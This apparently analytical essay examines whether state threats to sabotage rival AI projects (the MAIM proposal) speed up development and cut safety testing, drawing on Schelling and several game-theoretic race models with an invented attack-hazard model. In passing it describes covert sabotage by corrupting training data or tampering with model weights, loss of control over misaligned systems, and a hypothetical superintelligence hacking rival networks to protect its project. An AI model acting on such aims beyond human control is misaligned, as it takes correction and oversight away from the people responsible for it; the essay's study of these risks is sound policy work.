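# How threats to sabotage a rival's AI project affect its speed and its safety work

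## What sabotage threats are and why they might backfire

A sabotage threat is a state's open or implied threat to disrupt a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project through cyberattacks, insiders or physical force. Governments have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear work, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. Since 2025, some strategists have argued that sabotage, or just the threat of it, could stop any one country from building AI powerful enough to dominate the rest.

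When a rival threatens a state's AI project, these strategists expect the targeted state to hold back. But a government that fears an attack might instead try to finish before the attack comes, skip testing to save time, spread its chips over many sites, or hand the project to its military and close it to outsiders. The project could then be more dangerous than it would have been without the threat.

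### The threat that leaves something to chance

The reasoning behind sabotage threats dates from the Cold War. When a nuclear power threatens all-out war over a modest provocation, the threat is hard to believe because the war would ruin that power too. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in a book first published in 1960, looked for threats that work despite this problem. In his example, two people are in a boat, and the first threatens to capsize it and drown them both unless the second rows. The second does not believe him. But if the first starts rocking the boat so that it may tip over, the second has a reason to row, because neither can be sure what the next lurch will do.

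Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, meaning one that creates a risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. An ordinary threat promises a definite act, but here the threatener may or may not end up acting. The final decision is "not altogether under the threatener's control" because an accident, a false alarm, panic or a third party can determine what happens.

Two of Schelling's observations about such threats also apply to AI. He noted that a state can make such a threat without realising it, as a by-product of precautions taken for other reasons. A state whose hackers have access to a rival's power grid may be making one even if it has never mentioned sabotage. He also noted that the threat remains after a rival ignores it. A country that runs the risk for a month without harm has learned little, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't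 show that the game is safe.

The risk also accumulates over time. Schelling imagined exposing an opponent to a 1 per cent chance of disaster for every week that he fails to comply, which adds up to a little under 10 per cent over ten weeks and about 41 per cent over a year. The equivalent for an AI project is the attack hazard, the chance per month that a rival attacks and stops the project before its completion. Anyone facing a steady hazard has a motive to shorten their exposure to it. Schelling wanted compliance to be the only way to do that, so he advised creating the risk in such a way that "only the enemy's withdrawal can tranquilize the situation". In the boat, rowing is the only way to stop the rocking. It is much less clear that abandoning an AI project is the only way to escape sabotage, and most of the case for backfire rests on that difference.

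Sabotage threats also fit Schelling's theory imperfectly in other ways. A government usually plants malware in a foreign data centre deliberately, and Schelling thought poorly of threats of the form "I may act", because they show that the threatener still has a choice and might prefer not to act. Chance plays a smaller part, as when analysts misjudge the rival's progress, the malware spreads further than planned, or the victim retaliates and the conflict escalates. For the targeted state, however, the amount of uncertainty matters more than its source.

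Schelling also separated threats that keep an opponent from starting something from threats that make him stop. The second kind is harder to make work, since the threatener has to act first and keep up the pressure until the opponent gives way. Large AI projects are already running, so a demand that one halt short of some level of capability is at least partly a demand to stop, even though proposals for sabotage threats usually call them deterrence.

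### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal of this kind came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, and no state makes the bid because each can foresee this.

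Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base the proposal on two fears. One is that a rival will become dominant. They worry especially about intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers and so build their own successors. The first country to start this process might turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. It might reach superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, before other countries understood what had happened.

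The other fear is that the rival will fail to control what it builds. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In a weak system this is a nuisance that engineers can fix, but in a very capable one it could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, which puts them at the pessimistic end of the field.

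*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the two fears from China's perspective. If the United States builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, China may lose its independence to Washington. If the United States loses control of it, the system may disempower both countries, which would be no better for China. Either fear gives China a motive to interfere, but each calls for a different response from the targeted state. More safety work should reassure a rival that fears an accident, but not one that fears domination. It may even make the fear of domination worse, because a superintelligence that reliably follows orders is a more useful weapon.

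Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks as a ladder. It starts with espionage, because a state first has to find out what its rival is doing. Next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers might corrupt the training data or tamper with the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. If this is done well, the developer ends up with a disappointing system and doesn't know why. Above this are overt cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling or the power stations that supply it, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper broadly sympathetic to deterrence as an alternative to racing, stresses that the proposal keeps physical attack as a last resort.

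Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that MAIM already describes the AI powers' current position, so nobody has to adopt it. Their main reason is that sabotage is fairly easy. Training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide and depend on outside power supplies. Barnett and Scher agree that such a regime may be a default. If so, governments cannot avoid the side effects of sabotage threats by declining to make any, and can only influence the form they take.

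Barnett and Scher leave open whether world leaders would sabotage a rival's project even if they could. They note that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from present relations between the United States and China, and that most past sabotage took place in wartime. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts the proposal's picture of the rivalry but finds that the red lines, the activities that would trigger an attack, are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage may not be able to hold a project back for long. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, rejects the nuclear comparison because mutual assured destruction rests on retaliation, which a country can deliver after being attacked. Sabotage has to be carried out before the rival project has hurt anyone, and a country that waits too long may no longer be able to make a credible threat. Hendrycks and Khoja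 (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that suitable stabilising measures can turn the impulse to sabotage into a workable deterrent.

Most of this dispute is about whether a threat would stop the rival's project, and less attention has gone to what the project does in the meantime. A threat that is not credible enough to make a government give up its AI programme can still worry the government enough to change how it runs the programme.

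### Sabotage in the American policy debate

The idea has moved beyond a handful of papers. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works mainly on defence, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect the contest between the United States and China. AGI usually means AI that performs at a human level across a wide variety of tasks. One of the report's nine recommendations to American policymakers is to use an exercise based on an imagined scenario to work through "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from building AGI. The recommendation leaves the means of intervention open and calls for an exercise, not a plan for intervening, but it treats stopping a Chinese project as an option serious enough to rehearse.

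Exercises of this sort already exist for related questions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on the RAND Corporation's Day After AGI series. Participants receive a scenario that is both an acute crisis for American security or the economy and a sign that the world is on its way to being transformed by AI. Someone playing the National Security Advisor then leads them in discussing what the scenario implies and what the government should do.

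Proposals to use force had come up in the American debate before the 2026 report. The previous December, a commentary from CNAS (2025) described proposals ranging from a "Manhattan Project" for AGI to a policy of military preemption, modelled on nuclear deterrence, to stop anyone from building it. The commentary itself advised humility, on the grounds that nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do.

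*Superpowers and AGI* is also cautious about the fear of dominance. CNAS holds that building AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical supremacy, because the winner would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. The same recommendations call for the US to open diplomatic channels with China on AI, track the inputs to AGI better, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Beijing would find it hard to read a list that combines talks, surveillance, theft and possible intervention as reassurance, whatever its intent. Still, CNAS notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

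### The backfire argument

The claim that sabotage threats make AI more dangerous breaks down into five premises:

1. The targeted state sees a lasting, uncertain risk that a rival will attack its AI project.
2. It believes that finishing, hiding or hardening the project will lower that risk.
3. It therefore speeds the project up, disperses it or puts it under military control.
4. These responses reduce safety work or oversight.
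5. The added danger outweighs the danger that the threat removes by delaying or stopping projects.

The first three are strategic. Whether they hold depends on what governments believe about each other and how they act on those beliefs, so they could be true of one pair of countries and false of another even if the facts about chips and malware were the same. The last two are empirical. They concern what happens to safety work in hurried or secret projects, and how large the resulting risks are. The two kinds overlap somewhat, because beliefs about attack and defence can be right or wrong, and evidence can sometimes change them.

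Defenders of sabotage threats can hardly reject the first premise outright, because a threat deters a state only if that state sees some risk of attack. But they can dispute the uncertainty. A state that knew exactly which activities would provoke an attack could avoid them and work in peace, so some proposals tie the red line to intelligence recursion. The rival must also be able to tell whether anyone has crossed that line, however. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than MAIM's inventors acknowledge. CNAS likewise allows that the arrival of AGI may not be a distinct or observable event. A cautious developer could then be attacked because foreign analysts overestimated its progress. The more its leaders expect such mistakes, the less they can count on restraint to protect them.

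Some leaders may believe that outsiders can stop an AI project only during a window of vulnerability before it is finished. A completed system might help defend itself, or copies of its weights might already be in so many places that destroying one data centre would achieve little. Leaders who think this way will see completion as the end of the danger, but those who expect an attack just as they get close will see a sprint as the most provocative thing they could do. Barnett and Scher observe that a regime of sabotage threats needs security strong enough to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from stealing the models, yet weak enough to let rival governments look in and interfere. They also question whether repeated sabotage is possible, since each attack uses up a method and teaches the victim to defend against it. A state has every reason to harden its projects against rival governments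 too. *Against racing to AGI* warns that once projects resist cyberattack and covert sabotage, ballistic attack is the only threat left, and the situation becomes dangerously unstable.

The third premise is the most directly disputed. *Against racing to AGI* predicts the opposite response: under mutual deterrence, each side slows down, and the race and its pressures never begin. Barnett and Scher describe a similar mechanism, in which countries police themselves and avoid provocative development because they know how their rivals would respond. Both accounts are plausible. A government gives up fairly little when it trades a distant and uncertain prize for safety from attack. A few months from completion, the same government would be giving up much more, and would have only a short period of danger left to endure. The same threat could therefore slow a project in its early years and speed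 it up near the end, when safety work matters most. The response also depends on what a state believes about its rival, because a state that suspects the other side of continuing in secret will expect to fall behind if it slows down.

A project can disperse its chips, staff or copies of a model over many sites, so that no single attack is fatal, without speeding up. A military takeover does not require it to speed up either. The third premise needs only one of these responses to occur, so it is easier to satisfy than a claim about racing alone.

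The fourth premise is about the quality of the work. Safety time means the months that a project spends on testing and alignment (the effort to give AI systems the aims their developers intend) beyond what capability alone requires. A developer in a hurry can cut safety time without making the model look less impressive. Secrecy also does harm, because it leaves fewer people who are able to notice a problem and free to report it. But the premise could hold for some responses and fail for others. For example, locks that keep saboteurs away from the weights also keep out thieves, and may make a project safer.

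The fifth premise is a comparison, and evidence for the first four, however strong, cannot establish it. Nobody has good estimates of the real figures, but invented ones can illustrate the comparison. Suppose that without any threat a project has a 90 per cent chance of reaching completion, and that a completed project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The overall risk is 9 per cent. Now suppose that a sabotage threat cuts the chance of completion to 60 per cent, but that haste and secrecy raise the risk from a completed project to 15 per cent. The overall risk is again 9 per cent, before counting any chance that the sabotage starts a war. If haste and secrecy had raised the risk from a completed project only to 12 per cent, the overall risk would have fallen to 7.2 per cent, and the threat would have been worth making as long as it added less than 1.8 percentage points of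 risk from war. A threat can therefore damage safety work quite badly and still reduce the total risk, provided that it stops enough projects.

In a rough comparison, Barnett and Scher rate a world in which sabotage threats keep AI development slow as having a middling risk of loss of control and a high risk of war. They rate an American national project to win the race as high on both, and continued light government regulation as high for loss of control and middling for war. This seems to count against the fifth premise, since sabotage threats carry a lower risk of loss of control than either alternative. But the ratings are two analysts' judgements, and they don't cover a world in which the targeted states hurry despite real threats.

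## How a risk of attack changes the time worth spending on safety

The fourth premise of the backfire argument is that a state under threat will do less safety work. A short calculation shows that a threat pushes in this direction even on a careful government that knows its AI could cause a catastrophe and counts that as a grave loss. The model that follows is this report's own illustration. Its numbers are invented, so it can show the direction of the effect and the reason for it, but it is not a forecast.

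### A model of the trade-off

Suppose a project needs T months of capability work to produce a system that functions but may be dangerous. Its government then chooses to spend s months on safety before completing the project. Until completion, a rival may attack and stop the project, with a hazard rate of h per month. The chance of reaching completion is therefore e^(−h(T+s)), which falls with each added month.

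Safety work lowers the chance that the finished system causes a catastrophe. That chance is p0 with no safety work and p0 × e^(−s/k) after s months of it, where k is the number of months needed to remove about 63 per cent of whatever risk remains. Testing finds more problems in the first months than in later ones.

Success is worth 1 to the government, a project that the rival stops is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −L. If the system reaches completion with a catastrophe risk of p, the expected payoff is (1 − p) − Lp, or 1 − (1 + L)p. Multiplying by the chance of getting that far gives the quantity that the government wants to make as large as possible:

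e^(−h(T+s)) × [1 − (1 + L) × p0 × e^(−s/k)]

Suppose the government is wondering whether to spend one more month on safety. The month costs it h times whatever completion would be worth now, because h is the chance that an attack comes in that month and takes the prize away. The cost is therefore h × [1 − (1 + L)p]. In return the catastrophe risk falls by about p/k. Each unit of risk removed is worth 1 + L, since a catastrophe turns a gain of 1 into a loss of L, so the benefit is (1 + L)p/k. Early on, p is high and the benefit exceeds the cost. The government should stop when the two are equal:

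h × [1 − (1 + L)p] = (1 + L)p/k

Moving the terms in p to one side gives (1 + L)p × (h + 1/k) = h, and so the risk at which the government stops, its accepted risk, is

p = hk / [(1 + L)(1 + hk)]

To find the safety time, set this equal to p0 × e^(−s/k) and solve for s, with ln as the natural logarithm:

s = k × ln[(1 + L) × p0 × (1 + hk) / (hk)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to spend no time on safety. The table uses k = 6, L = 4 and p0 = 0.3, which means that six months of safety work remove 63 per cent of the risk, a catastrophe is four times as bad as success is good, and an untested system has a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

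| Attack hazard per month | Chance of an attack within a year | Best safety time | Accepted risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 19.7 months | 1.1% |
| 2% | 21% | 15.8 months | 2.1% |
| 5% | 45% | 11.2 months | 4.6% |
| 10% | 70% | 8.3 months | 7.5% |

Raising the hazard from 1 per cent to 5 per cent shortens the safety work by eight and a half months and makes the completed system about four times as likely to cause a catastrophe. The government's values and its knowledge of the danger are the same in both rows.

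But even as the hazard rises without limit, safety time falls only to about 2.4 months, and the accepted risk rises only to 1/(1 + L), here 20 per cent. Above that risk, the government expects the completed system to do more harm than good, so it would rather let the rival stop the project than finish it.

The number of months worth spending on safety does not depend on T, the length of the capability work. A project faces the same danger while building the system whatever its government decides about testing afterwards, so only the hazard during the safety months affects how many are worth having. This is a problem for anyone making threats, because during those months a rival's analysts can see a working system that nobody has released yet.

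A constant risk of attack makes a government act as if it were impatient. An impatient person values a reward less the longer it takes to come, and so does a government that may lose its project at any moment, because the reward may never come. The hazard enters the formula exactly as an interest rate would. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, find the same effect for a much larger risk, human extinction. In their model, a constant yearly chance of extinction is added to people's discount rate, the rate at which they mark down the future, so people who come to think extinction is more likely have less reason to invest in preventing it. Growiec and Prettner put the discount rate in macroeconomic models at around 5 per cent a year. An attack hazard of 1 per cent a month is equivalent to 12 per cent a year, and a hazard of 5 per cent a month to 60 per cent a year. With no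 threat and only the 5 per cent discount rate, the government in the table would spend almost 25 months on safety.

Because hazards and discount rates add up, a sabotage threat reduces safety time most in a project that is not already in a hurry. Suppose a government already behaves as if it faced a 5 per cent monthly hazard, perhaps because a competitor may finish first. An extra percentage point from sabotage shortens its safety time by only 0.8 months, from 11.2 to 10.4. If the initial hazard is 1 per cent, the same increase shortens safety time by almost four months. So if the AI race is as frantic as its critics think, a moderate sabotage threat may reduce safety work only a little further.

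### Where the assumptions could fail

The model assumes that finishing the project ends the danger of attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, gives this some support by arguing that a side which reaches superintelligence before an attack will be able to prevent one, and so nullify its rival's threats. But a finished system still runs in buildings that missiles can reach, at least until it finds a way to stop them. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival later destroys the finished system and all its benefits. Success is then worth 0.5 instead of 1, while a catastrophe is as bad as before. At a 5 per cent hazard, safety time rises from 11.2 months to 14.8 and the accepted risk falls to 2.6 per cent. If the benefits also lie far in the future, and the finished project stays as exposed as the unfinished one, the government gains nothing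 by hurrying.

A second assumption is that safety work takes its own time, separate from capability work. Race models often assume something similar. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, for example, has each actor divide its resources between a technology's performance, which helps it win, and its safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. In practice, some safety work can run alongside capability work. If the project does six months' worth of safety work in parallel, then in the model the government still stops at the same accepted risk, but six months sooner. At a 5 per cent hazard, the parallel work makes the system safer only if it exceeds 11.2 months' worth, because the risk is then already below the accepted level when the capability work ends. Better methods help more reliably. If researchers learned to remove 63 per cent of the risk in three months instead of six, safety time at the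 same hazard would fall to 7.3 months and the accepted risk to 2.6 per cent.

The government also has to count a catastrophe as its own loss. The risk it accepts is inversely proportional to 1 + L. At a 5 per cent hazard, a government that thinks a catastrophe is no worse than losing the project (L = 0) accepts a 23 per cent risk and spends about a month and a half on safety. One that thinks a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as success is good (L = 99) accepts a 0.2 per cent risk and spends 29 months. Differences this large between leaders could easily outweigh the effect of a threat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In the model, a government would accept that much risk only if L were low, the hazard were very high, or it believed that being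 stopped was much worse than 0.

Honestly underestimating the risk can do as much damage as being indifferent to catastrophe. A government that values catastrophe at L = 4 but estimates the untested system's risk at 6 per cent, when it is really 30 per cent, also stops safety work after a month and a half. It then accepts a 23 per cent risk while believing the risk is 4.6 per cent.

Defenders of sabotage threats have most reason to reject the last assumption, that the hazard is the same whatever the government does. MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*, can deter a state only if the risk of attack depends on what that state does. Besides holding back, the targeted state may be able to lower the hazard by reassuring its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries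 if AI gave it a decisive advantage. It concludes that such promises might keep worried rivals from becoming concerned enough to start a preventive conflict. The promises work best when rivals are unsure of American intentions. If rivals are already convinced of the worst, credible commitment would probably require great political effort and technical breakthroughs, according to the paper.

How the parties behave can raise or lower the risk of attack. If a rival attacks whenever it sees a nearly finished system, the risk rises just as safety work begins. If the risk instead falls during safety work, the incentive to hurry can disappear.

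The model also leaves out the option of giving up. Suppose the capability work takes 24 months and certain success is worth 1 to the government. At the outset, the project is worth 0.61 if the hazard is 1 per cent a month and 0.13 if it is 5 per cent. A settlement worth 0.3, such as a treaty that shares the benefits of AI, would be worse than continuing in the first case and better in the second. A threat that shortens safety work can therefore also make a government willing to stop, and finding the net effect on total risk would take a separate calculation. Once the capability work is done, however, the project facing the 5 per cent hazard is worth 0.44, so its government would no longer accept the settlement.

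### Rivals who may finish first

In most published race models, teams hurry because a competitor may win, and no team attacks another. The standard starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

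When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or full safety if that is 1 or more. With two teams (n = 2), full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Raising the number of teams to five increases it to 80 per cent. With two teams and half the enmity, both teams choose full safety.

The attack-hazard model leaves out enmity by assuming that a government values the outcome at 0 if a rival stops its project. That value may be too high, because the government might expect the saboteur to go on to dominate it, and might value that outcome at −1. At a 5 per cent hazard, changing the value from 0 to −1 doubles the accepted risk to 9.2 per cent and cuts safety time from 11.2 months to 7.1. The attacker's intentions therefore affect both how likely an attack is and how much the targeted state will risk to avoid one.

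Haste can come from market competition as well as from enmity between states. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed and raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, which the lone government in the attack-hazard model would never do. A sabotage threat would add to any haste the market had already caused.

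### Whether a worse catastrophe restrains the race

In the attack-hazard model, a government that fears catastrophe more takes more care. The race models give different results on this point, depending on what happens in each if one side waits.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, the added danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first drops to x, which is less than a half.

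A country that accelerates while the other stays at baseline therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. With the invented values A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c is 3, each country does better by doing what it expects the other to do. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and think that verification could help countries reach the better outcome.

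When the rival has already accelerated, though, c makes no difference, because it falls on both countries anyway. The choice then comes down to the gain of 2 from accelerating. But if rivals reliably sabotaged accelerated projects and left baseline ones alone, and the expected damage was more than 2, staying at baseline would be better whatever the other side did. If they attacked both kinds of project alike, the damage would be the same for either choice, and the race would go on as before. The RAND model doesn't include this sabotage, but the arithmetic follows from its payoffs.

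Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are already racing to deploy AGI. The chance that the AGI is safe is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed of learning. The curve has the same shape as in the attack-hazard model, but with λ in place of 1/k and an untested system certain to fail. The leader invests I and, if the AGI is safe, wins most of its value V. The follower gets a share S, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the AGI is unsafe, both states lose D.

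Each state deploys once its payoff from leading exceeds its payoff from following. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, where π is the chance of safety, appears in both payoffs and cancels, so a state deploys once the value of AGI reaches I/[(1 − 2S)π], whatever the size of D. The leader breaks even only when AGI is worth (I + (1 − π)D)/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where states deploy at an expected loss. With I = 1, S = 0, π = 0.7 and D = 10, a state deploys once AGI is worth 1.4 but breaks even only at 5.7. Doubling D raises the break-even value to 10, but the state still deploys at 1.4.

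The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster, so waiting does not make disaster less likely. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. A credible power to sabotage would make the AI race more like the standoff, because a state that could stop its rival's deployment would no longer have to choose between deploying first and submitting. This is probably the best argument for sabotage that formal race theory offers, but the power helps only the state that holds it, and the threatened state still faces the attack hazard.

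In other models, fear of catastrophe can encourage restraint because restraint reduces the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause and maximise safety. If both consider losing control bad enough, pausing is in each one's interest. If they consider it much less bad, states that are nearly level both race. In between, pausing may depend on each state trusting the other to pause, or the leader may pause while the laggard takes the opportunity to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the outcome largely depends on whether a loser's AI can also cause doom. If only the winner's AI can, mutual pausing is the sole equilibrium only when doom is certain. If a loser's misaligned AI can too, mutual pausing is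 the sole equilibrium across a range of high probabilities of doom.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while a safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm's system is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low. If it is high, they pace themselves, and a firm with a lead pauses to let safety or its competitor catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist. The model is about firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

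In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can escape the disaster hazard by slowing down, so a greater danger makes it more cautious. An attack hazard has the opposite effect, because a state facing a fixed chance of sabotage can escape it only by finishing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that impatience favours racing over pacing. Since a fixed attack hazard works like impatience, adding one to their model should make pacing harder to sustain.

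### What rivals know, and when they attack

The spying that sabotage threats require can affect safety before anyone attacks. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing a rival's capability can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, which means skill can count for up to twice as much as cutting corners, both teams choose full safety if neither knows any team's capability. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. It rises to 42 per cent if both capabilities are public, because a leader that can see a competitor close behind cuts its safety just enough to stay in front.

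Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. When firms can hide new capabilities for some time after developing them, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its competitor responds. The models differ in when firms make their choices. Armstrong and colleagues have each team set its safety level once, so more information can only intensify the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting, and a firm that sees its competitor speed up can do the same, which makes speeding up less tempting. Real AI projects change their plans all the time, which favours Fudenberg and Koh's model, though perhaps less so in the last months. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from deployment, then to set off a sprint near the end, when the laggard sees that it is about to lose.

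*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, first models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each country can sabotage the other. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country adopts a policy of sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" arising from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps cooperation in games of this kind. In the repeated game by Abraham and colleagues, two countries can sustain a baseline pace if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady progress brings enough benefit in the meantime.

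In Root's final version, the accumulated dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation can give the two countries a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. The one-round version is worse for safety work because it is a prisoner's dilemma. Sabotage is each country's best policy whatever the other does, so a government that slowed down or tested more carefully would gain no protection from attack. It would face a fixed risk of attack, as in the attack-hazard model, and have the same reason to cut its testing short.

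## Racing to finish before an attack can come

A government that cannot make its rivals less willing to attack can still try to shorten the window of vulnerability, the time in which an attack would work. The window opens when a project becomes worth attacking and closes when rivals can no longer stop the project from outside or no longer dare to try.

A government can protect its AI project from attack in three ways. It can finish the AI and rely on the completed system for protection. It can harden the site, for instance by burying the data centre, so that attacks fail. Or it can gain the means to retaliate, so that even a successful attack would bring the attacker too much harm. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, which give each some protection against a missile strike on its data centres. The threat of retaliation protects less well against an insider who secretly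 corrupts the training data, since the victim may never find out who sent him. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can attribute the attack. If so, a state worried about covert sabotage has to rely on speed or hardening.

### Whether a finished AI would protect its owner

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that a side that finishes first can prevent an attack. He likens this to a veto over the rival's strategy, and so doubts that sabotage threats would hold a project back. A government that believes him has an obvious reason to speed up its project to escape the danger.

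The argument depends on an unstated premise, that an advanced AI would protect its owner quickly. But missiles can still reach the data centre when training ends, and the AI can't stop them until somebody manufactures interceptors. Hendrycks and colleagues list weapons that a superintelligence might make possible, including an anti-missile shield and ways to locate hidden nuclear launchers. They also note that the American Strategic Defense Initiative spent heavily on a shield during the Cold War and never produced one that could stop every missile.

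Software is easier to change than hardware. A very capable AI might find and repair the flaws in its own data centre's code within days, or break into the networks a rival would use to order an attack. A project that finished first would therefore probably be protected from hacking some time before it was protected from missiles, and until then it would have little safety from a rival willing to use them.

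Mazarr's own account of AI progress also counts against a quick escape from the threat of attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, unevenly across fields, with many of its advantages taking years to become tangible because people have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. The same delay would apply to interceptors, which also have to be manufactured. His two positions are consistent if he means them as alternatives. A sudden breakthrough would let the winner escape the threat, while gradual progress would offer no single moment that justified an attack. Either would be a difficulty for MAIM, but only the sudden breakthrough gives a state much reason to race to finish before it can be attacked.

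But leaders will act on their expectations, which may be wrong. Mazarr accepts that a government that believed AI could bring a sudden, decisive advantage might behave dangerously even if no such advantage existed. He finds little sign of this belief so far. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports on Chinese thinking describe a gradual contest in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. The second premise of the backfire argument, that the targeted state expects to be safer once it finishes, is therefore weak at present. Mazarr warns, though, that crossing one dramatic threshold could change minds in both governments.

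A sprint can also provoke the attack it is meant to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues note that pursuing a decisive breakthrough could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes". Halving the remaining time makes an attack less likely only if the monthly risk less than doubles. Suppose a project has twelve months to run and a 2 per cent risk of attack each month, which gives a 21 per cent chance of an attack before completion. Cutting the schedule to six months lowers that chance to 11 per cent if the monthly risk stays the same. If the rival notices the sprint and the monthly risk rises to 5 per cent, the chance becomes 26 per cent, and the government has cut its safety work without making an attack less likely.

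### How long an intelligence recursion would last

Whether a project can finish before rivals attack depends heavily on how long it takes to get from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja report David Abecassis's argument that this could take only days or weeks. Rivals would then have no time to respond, so threatening to attack any project that began a recursion would be irrelevant. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years, which they consider plenty for sabotage.

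These views imply very different research speeds. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if they sped up research only tenfold overall, they would complete a decade of AI development in a year. Doing it in three weeks would require research to go about 170 times faster than normal. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, has talked of doing a decade's research in a year or a month, and a month would require a 120-fold speed-up. The time needed also depends on how close superintelligence is when the recursion begins. If it were only two years of ordinary research away, a tenfold speed-up would reach it in about ten weeks.

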